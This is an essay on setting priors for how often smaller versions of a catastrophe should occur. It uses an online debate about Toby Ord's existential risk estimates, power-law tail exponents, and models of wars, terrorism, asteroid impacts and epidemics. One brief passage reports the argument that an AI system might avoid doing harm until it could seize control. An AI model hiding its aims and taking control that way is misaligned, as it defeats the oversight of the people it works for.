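# Setting priors over how severe a new kind of catastrophe would be

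## The dispute and the measures it turns on

Most kinds of disaster, including epidemics, wars, earthquakes and industrial accidents, vary widely in size. An epidemic can kill a dozen people or a large part of a continent. Where the record is long, a forecaster can count how often each size has occurred, but there are no past cases of human extinction to count. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, that extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or that have no precedent. One option is to estimate its probability from the record of smaller events. A danger that could kill everyone could presumably also kill a tenth of everyone, and presumably would do so more often. People who study these risks disagree about whether that presumption is sound, and about what to conclude when nobody has seen the smaller events.

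The disagreement appeared in brief in April 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had just published *The Precipice*, a book about the dangers that could end humanity's prospects, with a table of his personal estimates for the next hundred years. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, picked out three figures from the table that seemed surprisingly high. A commenter named Tobias went further. If engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers each have a 3% chance of causing extinction, Tobias asked, shouldn't we expect events that kill, say, 10% of people to happen much more often? Tobias added that we don't observe such events.

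The thread produced three answers:

- Tobias's own answer was yes: smaller events should be far more frequent than extinction, so their absence suggests that Ord's numbers are too high.
- Another commenter replied that some dangers have no common "mini-versions" (less severe events from the same mechanism), because whatever could kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill all of it.
- Richard Ngo replied that he did expect small engineered pandemics, but only once effective genetic engineering is widespread, so that not having seen one yet is weak evidence.

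These answers are compatible, since someone can agree with Tobias about how often smaller versions of a catastrophe should occur in the long run and with Ngo about how little the record so far can show.

### What Ord estimated

Ord's table gives about 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers, and about 1 in 50 for "other anthropogenic risks". That last group consists of dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes that a spacecraft brings back from another planet, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments. So the 3% in Tobias's question is a fair rounding for the first two entries and somewhat high for the third.

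The rest of the table shows why smaller events came up. Ord puts nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 and asteroids at 1 in a million. He puts AI systems that do not share human aims at 1 in 10, the largest entry, and the total at 1 in 6. His estimates are low for asteroids and natural pandemics, which have long records, and high for dangers with short records or none, where a reader would most want an outside check.

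Ord says that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA found this oddly confident for such a subject and thought that uncertainty about orders of magnitude might be more appropriate. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30, is nonetheless in line with the views of others who share his concerns. *Exaggerating the risks*, a blog series critical of such numbers, reports that many leading effective altruists put the chance of existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1.0% and 3.3%, which places Ord at the top of the range.

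Tobias's question also doesn't match Ord's table, because Tobias asked about extinction and Ord estimates existential catastrophe, which he defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". That could happen through extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever recovers, or a dystopia from which nobody ever escapes. MichaelA pointed out the mismatch in reply, adding that Ord seems to regard extinction as the most likely of the three.

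The difference matters for any argument from death tolls. If extinction accounts for half of Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, the chance of extinction is 1 in 60, and any number of smaller events inferred from it also halves. A permanent collapse might require far fewer deaths than extinction, which would bring its death toll closer to those of the 10% events. A lasting dystopia might require no deaths. Dystopias belong to the "other" group, so some unknown part of that group's 1 in 50 would produce no smaller death tolls to observe, however long anyone waited.

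### Rates and sizes

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim, or spreads over a range of possible values, before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. Bayes' rule then determines how far the evidence should change that probability. The more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival, the larger the shift towards that hypothesis. Ord's figures are his degrees of belief after weighing all he knows, including the efforts he expects people to make against each danger, so they are not priors in this sense. The forecaster in Tobias's question is at an earlier stage and needs two priors, one for how often a danger produces events and one for how large those events are.

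The first of these concerns the event rate, the average number of events in a given period. A 1 in 30 chance per century means about one event in 3,000 years, if the danger stays constant.

The second concerns the severity distribution, which is how probability is spread over the possible sizes of one kind of event. An event's size is the share of humanity it kills. The easiest way to describe the distribution is by its exceedance probability, the chance that an event is at least a given size. Multiplying this by the event rate gives the rate of events at least that large. Suppose a hypothetical danger produces two events per century that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, and one in fifty of those events kills at least 10%. Events that kill at least 10% then occur at a rate of 0.04 per century, or once in 2,500 years.

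Some authors use the year as their unit instead of the single event. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, another forum post, fits distributions to the share of the world's population killed in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000. An exceedance probability from such a fit is already a probability per year, so multiplying it by a number of wars would count the wars twice.

Much of the confusion in the 2020 thread comes from the phrase "kills 10%". It can mean at least 10%, which includes extinction, or about 10%, which needs a defined range. MichaelA sometimes used 5% to 25%. The commenter who had introduced mini-versions asked at one point whether killing 99% counted as killing 10%.

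Suppose 100 events each kill at least 1% of humanity, ten of them kill at least 10%, and one of those ten kills everyone. The reading "at least 10%" then covers ten events, and "at least 10% but not everyone" covers nine. If the sizes follow the power law described below, the band from 5% to 25% covers sixteen.

Exceedance probability can never rise with size, because every event that kills everyone also kills at least a tenth of people. So nobody can coherently hold that extinction is more probable than an event that kills at least 10%. But someone can coherently hold that extinction is more probable than an event in some band short of extinction. This means that the exceedance curve is nearly flat across the band, with few events stopping there and most of those that reach 10% killing everyone.

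### Power laws and their exponents

Whether smaller versions are "much more frequent" depends on how steeply the exceedance curve falls. The standard model for very uneven sizes is the power law, in which multiplying the size by a fixed factor always divides the exceedance probability by the same factor, wherever on the scale one starts. Above some minimum size,

P(size ≥ x) is proportional to x^(−a)

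and the number a is the tail exponent. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −a.

When event size increases tenfold, the exceedance probability falls by a factor of 10^a, where a is the tail exponent. That factor is about 4 for an exponent of 0.6, 10 for 1.0, and about 25 for 1.4. At 1.0, events ten times deadlier are also ten times rarer, so each tenfold range of sizes contributes equally to expected deaths. Larger events account for more of the expected deaths than smaller ones at 0.6, and for less at 1.4.

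Applying a power law to humanity as a whole requires an adjustment, because the law has no upper limit but the share of people killed cannot exceed 100%. A simple fix is to count every size above 100% as killing everyone, since a hazard twice as strong as needed for extinction kills the same number of people as one just strong enough.

The table takes Tobias's 3% per century as the chance of extinction and uses the curve to calculate the chances of less severe catastrophes. It assumes that events strike independently and at a constant rate, and each "at least" figure includes extinction.

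| Tail exponent | How much rarer an event ten times larger is | Chance per century of an event killing at least 10% | Chance per century of an event killing at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 4 times | 11% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 26% | 95% |
| 1.4 | about 25 times | 53% | over 99.9% |

From the top row to the bottom one, the expected number of events of at least 10% grows about sixfold, and the expected number of at least 1% grows about fortyfold. By comparison, Ord allows a factor of three on either side of his estimates, which is a ninefold range. The 10% events that Tobias asked about are a weak test, because even with an exponent of 1.0, a century without one is more likely than not. An exponent of 1.0 or more gives a sharper prediction for events of at least 1% of humanity, or roughly 80 million people today, since at least one in a century is then close to certain.

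These numbers depend on two assumptions, and each of the replies to Tobias is an objection to one of them. The first is that the danger has been present for the whole century, which Ngo would say is not true of engineered pandemics. The second is that a single power law holds from 1% to 100%, which would not be true of a danger without common mini-versions.

A power law also does not guarantee that smaller versions of a catastrophe are common, because that depends on the tail exponent. If the exponent is below about 0.3, events that kill everyone outnumber events that kill at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone.

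Many papers report the exponent of the probability density, which can be mistaken for the tail exponent. The density describes how concentrated probability is around each size. It is the slope of the exceedance curve with its sign reversed, so for a power law with tail exponent a, it is proportional to x^(−(a+1)). The density exponent is therefore always one larger than the tail exponent.

Suppose a paper reports a density exponent of 2.0 for some danger, and events killing at least 1% of humanity have come once a century. The tail exponent is one less, 1.0, so events killing at least 10% should come once in 1,000 years. A reader who mistakes the 2.0 for a tail exponent will divide the frequency by 100 instead of 10 and get once in 10,000 years. The error grows with severity, and for extinction the correct reading gives once in 10,000 years while the mistaken one gives once in a million.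 The opposite error, subtracting one from a number that is already a tail exponent, makes extinction look too likely by the same factor of 100.

The density exponent is still useful for comparing narrow bands of equal width. With a tail exponent of 1.0, events that kill between 10% and 11% of humanity are about 90 times as frequent as events that kill between 99% and 100%. But if the bands widen in proportion to size, such as 5% to 10% and 50% to 100%, the ratio is only 10. Both comparisons correctly set moderate events against nearly total ones, so saying that moderate events are "ninety times" or "ten times" as common means little without stating the bands.

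A published formula usually shows which exponent its authors mean. If it gives the probability of a size of at least x, its exponent is the tail exponent. If it gives a density, the tail exponent is the density's exponent minus 1. The shape parameter of the Pareto distribution, another name for the power law, is ordinarily the tail exponent. An exponent of 1 or less must also be a tail exponent unless the distribution is cut off at some maximum size, because a density that falls so slowly never adds up to a finite total.

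## The case that smaller versions are more frequent

Tobias argued from history that smaller catastrophes are more frequent. Quite a few pandemics have killed more than a tenth of people, Tobias said, and none has killed everyone. The examples were the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, though some historians now think the death toll of the latter is exaggerated. Some wars killed about 10% of the population of the countries that fought them, but far more wars killed a smaller share. Researchers usually model war deaths with a Pareto distribution, whose density falls steadily as the death toll rises, and Tobias thought that genocides and other atrocities would follow a similar pattern.

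This is good evidence that small disasters outnumber large ones, but it doesn't show by how much. Within single countries, wars and famines that kill 0.1% of people are clearly more common than those that kill 10%, but Tobias did not claim that they are 100 times more common. Those sizes differ by a factor of 100, so a frequency ratio of 100 would mean a tail exponent of 1.0, and a smaller ratio would mean a lower exponent.

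Michael Aird, who posted as MichaelA, defended a milder version. He proposed assuming that small events come earlier and more often than large ones unless there is a specific argument that the danger in question is different. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, because they destroyed two cities at a time when there were far too few of them to kill everyone. Aird thought AI might be an exception, since some people argue that an AI system could avoid doing harm until it was able to seize control, but he did not find the arguments for this very strong.

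Another commenter objected that the same reasoning would have gone badly wrong in 1917 or 1944. Aird answered that one surprise does not refute a forecast of rare events. Someone who expected a disaster like the 1918 influenza once every two centuries would have given it a 0.5% chance in 1917, which could still have been a good forecast when judged with those for the other 199 years.

If a danger stays constant over time, its smaller versions are likely to come first because they are more frequent. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.0 that holds up to 100%, one in 100 of the events that kill at least 1% of humanity kills everyone. The first such event therefore also has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone. With an exponent of 0.6, the chance rises to about 1 in 16, but people would still usually get a warning from a smaller catastrophe first.

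### Exponents by type of disaster

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson gathered published tail exponents for many kinds of disaster. The last two columns below show what his numbers would imply if each power law continued up to the death of everyone, which nobody expects for tornadoes.

| Type of disaster | Tail exponent for deaths | Events killing at least 10% but not everyone, for each one killing everyone | Expected deaths, relative to the tenfold range below |
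|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes, terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 24 | 0.4 times |
| Floods | 1.35 | 21 | 0.45 times |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 2.8 | 2.6 times |
| Wars, earthquakes | 0.41 | 1.6 | 3.9 times |
| Plagues | 0.26 | 0.8 | 5.5 times |

The third column is a problem for Tobias, who used wars and plagues as his examples. With Hanson's exponent for wars, the 10% events are only slightly more common than extinction, and with his exponent for plagues they are rarer. Much smaller events are still more common than extinction. With the war exponent, about 44 wars would kill at least one person in 10,000 for each war that killed everyone.

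These two exponents are also shaky. The one for plagues comes from whooping cough and measles, which are poor stand-ins for a pandemic. For wars, other researchers get higher numbers. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) fits a tail exponent of 0.53 (a density exponent of 1.53) to battle deaths. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review of the mathematics, gives a tail exponent of 0.80 (a density exponent of 1.80) for wars measured by deaths relative to the population of the countries involved. At 0.80, there would be about five 10% events for each extinction.

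Hanson's main interest was the last column. To see where it comes from, compare the events in one tenfold range of sizes with those in the next range up. The upper range contains fewer events by a factor of 10^a, where a is the tail exponent, but each of them kills ten times as many people. Expected deaths therefore change by a factor of

10 × 10^(−a) = 10^(1−a)

with each tenfold step. That is about 2.5 for an exponent of 0.6 and 0.4 for an exponent of 1.4. The effect compounds over several steps. Take all events that kill at least 0.01% of humanity, again with deaths capped at 100%. With an exponent of 0.6, about 77% of the expected deaths come from events that kill at least a tenth of humanity. With 1.4, about 5% do.

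Hanson concludes that anyone willing to spend money on preventing ordinary wars or earthquakes should spend far more on preventing extreme ones. He adds that large wars and plagues often begin as small ones that go wrong, in which case the best way to prevent the large ones may be to stop the small ones. His argument depends on the power law, which he treats as a reference case, and he warns that the exponents hold only within the range of the data. He also recognizes that some dangers produce few small events. For example, if a supernova ever kills anyone on Earth, it will probably kill many people.

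Hanson also noticed that exponents for deaths tend to be lower than exponents for physical energy. For earthquakes, the energy exponent is about 1 and the death exponent is 0.41, so deaths grow faster than the size of the shock. Hanson suggests that large shocks may cause social collapse, which kills more people than the shock itself, though he says the numbers do not prove this.

### How a continuum could arise

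Smaller versions of a new kind of disaster will be common if it has a continuum mechanism, meaning one that can stop at any severity. A forecaster needs such a mechanism to expect this pattern, because a table of past disasters gives no reason to expect it from a new kind.

The usual explanation for earthquakes and forest fires is self-organised criticality, in which strain builds up slowly until a small trigger sets off a chain reaction of unpredictable length. In *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, Clauset and Young thought this fit terrorism poorly, because the deaths in an attack depend on who is nearby as well as the weapon's force. A small bomb on an aircraft can kill more people than a large one on the ground. They instead proposed an explanation based on a contest between terrorists and states, which *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch,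 2007) developed into a model based on planning time.

The model begins with a group planning an attack. The longer the group plans, the deadlier the attack could be, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Potential deaths x therefore grow exponentially with planning time t:

x is proportional to e^(gt)

where g is the growth rate. But each further step of planning also carries a small risk that the police will arrest the planners, or that they will die or give up. The share of plots that survive for a time t therefore falls exponentially:

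share surviving is proportional to e^(−ht)

where h is the rate at which plots fail. An attack that kills x people needs a planning time proportional to ln(x)/g. Putting that time into the second formula gives

P(size ≥ x) is proportional to x^(−h/g)

which is a power law whose tail exponent is the failure rate divided by the growth rate. Neither of the two assumptions contains a power law. It appears because one exponential process limits another. The derivation also needs terrorists to start long and short plots about equally often. If they start fewer long ones, the exponent is higher.

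Clauset and his co-authors expected states and terrorists to be roughly evenly matched, with a slight advantage for states, which would put the tail exponent a little above 1. For attacks between 1968 and mid-2006 that killed at least 12 people, they found a tail exponent of 1.38 (a density exponent of 2.38), which is close to what they expected. In the model, this means that only one plot in 24 survives long enough to make its attack ten times deadlier.

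The authors call this a toy model and support it with examples, but nobody has measured its two rates directly. Planning for the attacks of 11 September 2001 had apparently been under way since 1996. The men who tried to bomb the London Underground on 21 July 2005 were copying an attack from two weeks earlier, and none of their four main charges exploded. The authors also assume that severity stops growing at some limit, which depends on the weapon, the target or the group's resources. The model gives a reason to expect many smaller versions below that limit, but no reason to think the limit is high enough for extinction.

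*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) presents a rival model that gives nearly the same result. In this model, terrorist cells merge at random, with large cells merging more often, and sometimes break up into individuals. If the number of people killed in a cell's attacks is proportional to its size, the death tolls eventually follow a power law with a density exponent of 2.5. The exponent estimated from 13,274 fatal attacks is 2.4, give or take 0.2. The model's exponent is the same whether infighting or the police break up the cells.

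Since both models fit, the fit cannot show which is right. Researchers can also rely on such a model too early. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) fits only power laws to the deaths in those conflicts, citing the merging-and-splitting model as the reason. The resulting exponents may be useful, but they are not further evidence that the sizes follow a power law.

The best evidence on why smaller catastrophes are more frequent comes from wars. The median interstate war since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths, and the Second World War caused 16.6 million. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) asked how a few wars become so much larger than the rest. They divided each year's deaths by the previous year's, using data from 1946 to 2008. Most ratios were near 1, but deaths sometimes rose tenfold or even a hundredfold in a year,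 about as often as they fell by the same factor. The researchers could reproduce the historical spread of war sizes by simulating wars with these ratios, but the simulated wars stayed too small when they left out escalation.

As in the planning model, a war's size changes by multiplication and the war can end at any point. But the same study found that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, while interstate wars show no such tendency. So even two kinds of war can differ in how readily small ones become large. The evidence on interstate wars comes from only 18 wars that lasted more than a year.

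### The scale-free argument

A more abstract argument doesn't depend on any particular mechanism. Suppose a forecaster knows of no size at which a danger starts to behave differently. Then an event that has killed a thousand people should be as likely to go on to kill ten thousand as one that has killed a million is to go on to kill ten million. A distribution with this property is called scale-free, and *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* proves that only power laws have it.

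The proof uses r(b), the share of events of any given size that go on to become b times larger. Becoming 100 times larger means becoming ten times larger twice, so r(100) must equal r(10) × r(10). In general, r(bc) = r(b) × r(c), and the only smoothly falling functions that satisfy this are powers, r(b) = b^(−a).

The argument is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows very little, but it doesn't give the exponent, which determines how common the smaller versions are. It also assumes that no size is special just because we don't know of one. Some special sizes are easy to name, such as the population of a country or of an island that an epidemic cannot reach.

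### Learning from common events

The continuum view also has a practical attraction. There is no data on extinction and little on very large disasters, but small disasters are common. If one curve covers them all, data on the small ones helps to estimate the rate of the large ones.

Clauset estimates a 43% chance per century of another interstate war at least as deadly as the Second World War. He got this figure by drawing war sizes at random from the 95 wars recorded between 1823 and 2003. Only one of those wars was that large, so the estimate depends heavily on a single event.

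The fitted power law gives a second estimate that uses more of the record. Of the 95 wars, 51 killed at least 7,061 people in battle, which is one every three and a half years. With a tail exponent of 0.53, about one in 61 of these wars should be as large as the Second World War, or one every 217 years, which is a 37% chance per century. Leaving out the Second World War, which is one of the 51, raises the exponent only to about 0.57 and lowers the chance to about 29%. A forecaster with data only on the smaller wars would therefore still have seen a war of that size as a serious possibility.

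Whether the curve can be followed further, to wars hundreds of times deadlier than any on record, is a separate question.

### One premise, two conclusions

People have used the continuum view to argue both that estimates of extinction risk are too high and that the world worries too little about extreme events. It can support both arguments because it only links the rate of large events to the rate of small ones, so the estimated risk of extinction falls if small events are missing and can rise if they are plentiful.

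Tobias's argument is of the first kind. Suppose a forecaster decides that some danger causes at most one event per century that kills at least 1% of humanity. The rate of extinction can then be at most 0.16% per century with an exponent of 1.4, 1% with an exponent of 1.0, and about 6% with an exponent of 0.6. Ord's 3% is too high if the exponent is above about 0.76, as it is in the first two cases, and acceptable in the third.

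So it matters what one compares an engineered pandemic to. Terrorist attacks have a tail exponent well above the line, which supports Tobias. Hanson's figure for plagues is well below it. Clauset and colleagues found a tail exponent of about 0.5 for chemical and biological attacks alone, but they had data on only 19 attacks, counted injuries as well as deaths, and consider the casualty figure for the largest attack too high.

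Epidemics have also been the main evidence for the opposite conclusion. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) finds "a marked potentially existential risk for humanity" in major pandemics over about 2,500 years. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, puts the tail exponent for pandemic deaths clearly below 1 and argues that average death tolls are therefore a bad basis for decisions. But Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyses the data and finds that distributions with much thinner tails could fit equally well.

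Hanson's curve for war deaths can support either conclusion. If a war strong enough to kill most people would kill everyone, the curve gives a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per year. That is nearly 10% per century, about a hundred times Ord's figure for nuclear war. If people differ widely in their ability to survive, the same curve gives about a 1 in 500,000 chance per year of a war that leaves fewer than a hundred people alive, which Hanson assumes is too few for humanity to survive. That is about 0.02% per century, a fifth of Ord's figure.

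## The case that some dangers have no common smaller versions

The main objection to Tobias began with asteroids. The commenter who coined the phrase "common mini-versions" argued that only a narrow band of asteroid sizes would kill about 10% of people, while every asteroid above a certain size would kill everyone. The commenter concluded that an event that kills 10% should not be much more likely than one that kills everyone, and should probably be less likely.

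If so, asteroids have a threshold mechanism, meaning one that does little harm below some point and nearly total harm above it. Accidental physics disasters are a clearer example. The commenter mentioned experiments that might ignite the atmosphere, create a black hole, or tip empty space into a more stable state that would spread and destroy everything in its path. Each process would kill nobody if it failed to start, but once started it would sustain itself, with no reason to stop after killing a tenth of humanity. Aird accepted this but thought such accidents far less likely than engineered pandemics.

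The commenter thought that only some dangers lack common smaller versions. Natural pandemics clearly have them. Whether engineered pandemics do depends on how much harder it is to make a pathogen that kills everyone than one that kills a tenth of people, and on what its makers want. The commenter also put AI among the dangers without common smaller versions, which Aird disputed.

Another argument was that dangers nobody has thought of yet should be disproportionately of the threshold kind. If a danger often produced small disasters, people would have noticed them, and it would no longer be unknown. Aird partly agreed, but only about dangers that are already possible today. He added that the lack of small disasters from unknown causes is also some reason to think there are few unknown dangers.

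### How wide the asteroid band is

Aird replied that the band may be narrow, but it contains many more asteroids because small ones are far more common than large ones. A short calculation shows whether the greater number of asteroids outweighs the narrowness of the band.

Let D be the hazard size, which is the physical magnitude of the cause (here the asteroid's diameter) as distinct from the deaths it causes. Suppose that impacts by asteroids larger than D occur at a rate proportional to D^(−a). Partial killing, meaning at least 10% of people but not everyone, starts at a diameter D1, and total killing starts at D2. Impacts that kill at least 10% then occur at a rate proportional to D1^(−a), and impacts that kill everyone occur at a rate proportional to D2^(−a). Dividing one rate by the other and subtracting the total event itself gives

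partial events per total event = (D2/D1)^a − 1

*Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* (Salotti, 2022) uses an exponent of 2.354 for the number of near-Earth asteroids. Rounding it down to 2.3 slightly favours the commenter. Total events are then more frequent than partial ones only if D2 is less than about 1.35 times D1. An asteroid's energy grows with the cube of its diameter, so extinction would have to begin below about two and a half times the energy that kills a tenth of people. If D2 is three times D1, there are between 11 and 12 partial events for each total one.

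The exponent matters as much as the width of the band. If a hazard's sizes have an exponent of 1.0, total killing is more frequent than partial killing as long as D2 is less than twice D1. With an exponent of 0.5, this is true as long as D2 is less than four times D1. So even a fairly wide band can contain few events if large causes are nearly as common as small ones.

Aird took his evidence from Ord's book, which puts the chance of an impact in an average century at about 1 in 6,000 for asteroids between 1 and 10 km across and about 1 in 1.5 million for larger ones. Impacts in the lower range are therefore about 250 times as frequent, close to the 200 times that the formula gives for a tenfold ratio of diameters. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a more recent model of the near-Earth asteroid population, supports the first figure. It estimates 1.51 to 1.74 impacts per million years by asteroids larger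 than 1 km, or about a 1 in 6,000 chance per century.

The ratio of 250 is a direct answer to the commenter only if asteroids start to kill part of humanity at 1 km and all of it at 10 km, and estimates of both sizes vary widely. Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, reports that Chapman and Morrison put the threshold for a global catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a quarter of humanity, at about 1.5 km in 1994. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gives 3 km as the best estimate at that time. Chapman (2003), in *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, thought a 3 km asteroid could kill a billion people or more, roughly a sixth of the population then.

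The asteroid size at which everyone would die is harder to place. Boslough argues that it is probably above 5 km, since asteroids of that size hit the Earth about once every 30 million years and mass extinctions are rarer. The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs was about 10 km across, but Salotti thinks some places on Earth would remain safe after an impact of that size. He takes 100 km as his reference size for human extinction, because the impact would release enough energy to boil the top 200 metres of the oceans. Even then he calls extinction highly probable, though not certain.

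The table applies the formula to these estimates with an exponent of 2.3. The 4 km row shows roughly where the two kinds of event become equally common if catastrophe begins at 3 km.

| Global catastrophe begins at | Everyone dies from | Catastrophes with survivors, for each one that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 4 km | 0.9 |
| 3 km | 5 km | 2.2 |
| 3 km | 10 km | 15 |
| 1.5 km | 10 km | 78 |
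| 3 km | 100 km | about 3,200 |

The commenter's claim holds only in the first row, which Boslough's argument makes unlikely. The table counts only catastrophes that kill at least a quarter of humanity. A somewhat smaller asteroid would kill a tenth of humanity, so including those events would raise every number in the last column. The commenter later withdrew the claim that events killing a tenth of humanity are substantially less likely than extinction.

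The thresholds also depend on where the asteroid lands. Boslough points out that an impact on land might start fires whose soot blocks the sun, while the same asteroid might do little global harm if it landed in a deep ocean. Suppose that one impact in ten happens in a place where a 5 km asteroid is enough to kill everyone, and that the other nine require 10 km. If catastrophe begins at 3 km, this raises the rate of extinction by about 40%. The number of catastrophes with survivors for each extinction falls from 15 to about 10, so most catastrophes would still leave survivors.

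All of this depends on how deaths vary with impact energy, which nobody has measured. *Sensitivity to Uncertainty in Asteroid Risk Assessment (Global Effects)* (Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues, 2019) examined a standard model in which the share of people affected rises gradually with energy, from regional weather disruption to global extinction. The paper says the model rests completely on assumptions, and it found that the estimated risk was most sensitive to the point at which global effects begin. *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold* (Baum, 2018) allows that there may be no such threshold. The number of asteroids of each size is therefore much better known than the width of the band.

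These are also long-run averages, and the ratio for the coming century is different. Large asteroids are the easiest to find, and Boslough puts the current risk from 10 km asteroids at zero because astronomers would already have discovered any on a collision course. Since surveys rule out extinction-sized asteroids first, smaller ones make up an even larger share of the remaining risk. Large comets are an exception because they can arrive from the outer solar system with only a few years' warning.

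### Outbreaks that die out or take off

An epidemic always starts small, but it can still have a threshold in its reproduction number R, the average number of people one case infects while nearly everyone is still susceptible.

If R is below 1, each generation of cases is on average smaller than the one before, so every outbreak eventually dies out. An outbreak that starts with one person averages 1/(1−R) cases, or ten when R is 0.9. Suppose the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events. With R at 0.9, about 19% of outbreaks reach 10 cases, 1.7% reach 100, and 0.001% reach 1,000.

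When each case of a disease infects fewer than one other person on average (R below 1), the same process produces small and large outbreaks, but outbreaks much larger than a certain cut-off are extremely rare. When R is 0.9, the cut-off is roughly 200 cases. Outbreaks of at least 100 cases are then about 11 times rarer than outbreaks of at least 10, but outbreaks of at least 1,000 are more than a thousand times rarer than outbreaks of at least 100. The cut-off rises to roughly 20,000 cases when R is 0.99. When R is exactly 1, there is no cut-off and outbreak sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5. According to *Outbreak size distributions in epidemics with multiple stages* (2012), the same exponent applies to any such process with a single type of case. A forecaster who saw many small outbreaks of a disease with R below 1 would be wrong to extend the power law that fits them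 to an outbreak affecting all of humanity.

If R is above 1, an outbreak can still die out by chance, for example because the first person infects nobody. Let q be the probability that an outbreak starting from one case dies out. This happens only if the chain of infection from each person whom the first case infects also dies out. With a Poisson distribution, that gives

q = e^(−R(1−q))

and the answer is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. For an R of 1.5, q is about 0.42.

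The other 58% of outbreaks keep growing until they run short of susceptible people. If a share z of the population eventually catches the disease, each person has a probability of e^(−Rz) of escaping it, so

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

When R is 1.5, z is about 0.58, the same as the probability of taking off, because substituting 1 − q for z turns one equation into the other.

Outbreaks that die out do so early. With an R of 1.5, they average fewer than three cases, and fewer than one in a million of them reach 100. In a country of ten million people, the disease would therefore infect either a handful of people or nearly six million. Small outbreaks are common, but outbreaks that reach 1% or 10% of the population are very rare. Repeated introductions make a large epidemic hard to avoid, because the chance that five separate introductions all die out is only about 1%.

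This supports the commenter, but only for one pathogen with a fixed R and only for infections. R varies between pathogens, and in this model a disease infects a tenth of the population if R is about 1.05 and half of it if R is about 1.4. As with asteroids, medium-sized epidemics come from a narrow range of causes, so their frequency depends on how many new pathogens have an R in that range.

The death toll also depends on the share of infected people who die. A disease that infects 58% of people and kills 1% of those infected kills about 0.6% of the population. To kill a tenth of the population, it would have to kill about 17% of those infected. Since pathogens differ in how deadly they are, death tolls can vary widely even if there is a sharp threshold for infections. That fits the record of natural pandemics, which the commenter agreed have smaller versions.

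Complete extinction is also difficult in the same model. Even with an R of 10, about one person in 22,000 would escape infection, or roughly 360,000 people out of eight billion. Aird likewise thinks a pathogen is much more likely to kill a very large number of people than to kill everyone. He thinks a pandemic would more probably cause an existential catastrophe indirectly, through a collapse among the survivors.

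### What control measures and uneven contacts change

The model assumes that people do nothing about the outbreak. If they respond and push R below 1, the epidemic ends up not much larger than it was at that point, so control measures can produce the medium-sized outbreaks that are otherwise missing.

Suppose that cases keep doubling and that control has the same chance of succeeding during each doubling. Outbreak sizes then follow a power law, for the same reason as in the model of terrorist planning. If the chance of control is one half per doubling, the tail exponent is 1.0. If it is one quarter, the exponent is about 0.4, so large epidemics are much more common relative to small ones. But a disease that spreads unnoticed for many doublings would cause few outbreaks of intermediate size. The power law also ends once there are too few people left to infect.

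In many diseases, a few people, often called superspreaders, cause most of the infections. Oz, Rubinstein and Safra (2020) show in *Superspreaders and High Variance Infectious Diseases* that when transmission is very uneven, an outbreak may fail to take off even though R is above 1. If R stays at 1.5 but the Poisson distribution is replaced with a negative binomial (a common model for uneven counts) with a dispersion parameter of 0.1, the share of cases that infect nobody rises from 22% to about 76%, and the share of outbreaks that die out rises from 42% to 93%.

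Superspreading does not make the outbreaks that take off any smaller. *The role of super-spreaders in modeling of SARS-CoV-2* (2022) notes that differences in how much people transmit do not change the equation for the final size, so these outbreaks still reach about 58% of the population. Superspreading alone therefore makes tiny outbreaks more common, but not medium-sized ones.

Large outbreaks are smaller if people vary in how easily they catch the disease, because the most susceptible tend to catch it first and leave a more resistant population behind. If susceptibility follows an exponential distribution and is independent of how much people transmit, an epidemic with an R of 1.5 reaches a third of the population instead of 58%. For a given pathogen, there is still a gap in size between the large outbreaks and those that die out early.

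Some patterns of contact also blur the threshold at an R of 1. *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (2025) models superspreaders who tend to infect other superspreaders. In one case with R below 1, a weak tendency of this kind raised the 99th percentile of outbreak size from about 100 cases to about 1,000. A stronger tendency can sustain an epidemic that would otherwise die out. A forecaster who knew only the average R could then place a disease on the wrong side of the threshold.

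*Finite-time scaling for epidemic processes with power-law superspreading events* (Falcó and Corral, 2021) studies the more extreme case in which the number of people each case infects follows a power law. There is still a sharp boundary between dying out and taking off, but only in the limit of infinite time. Over any finite period, the chance that an outbreak is still going changes smoothly as R passes 1. A threshold in the underlying mechanism may therefore be hard to recognise in a short record.

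### Unequal resistance to harm

The asteroid argument assumes that a strong enough disaster kills everyone. Tobias had already questioned this, pointing to people in remote villages, in submarines, on aircraft and on the International Space Station. Ngo asked in reply whether six people on a space station could repopulate the world. The disagreement is partly about how much people differ in their ability to survive.

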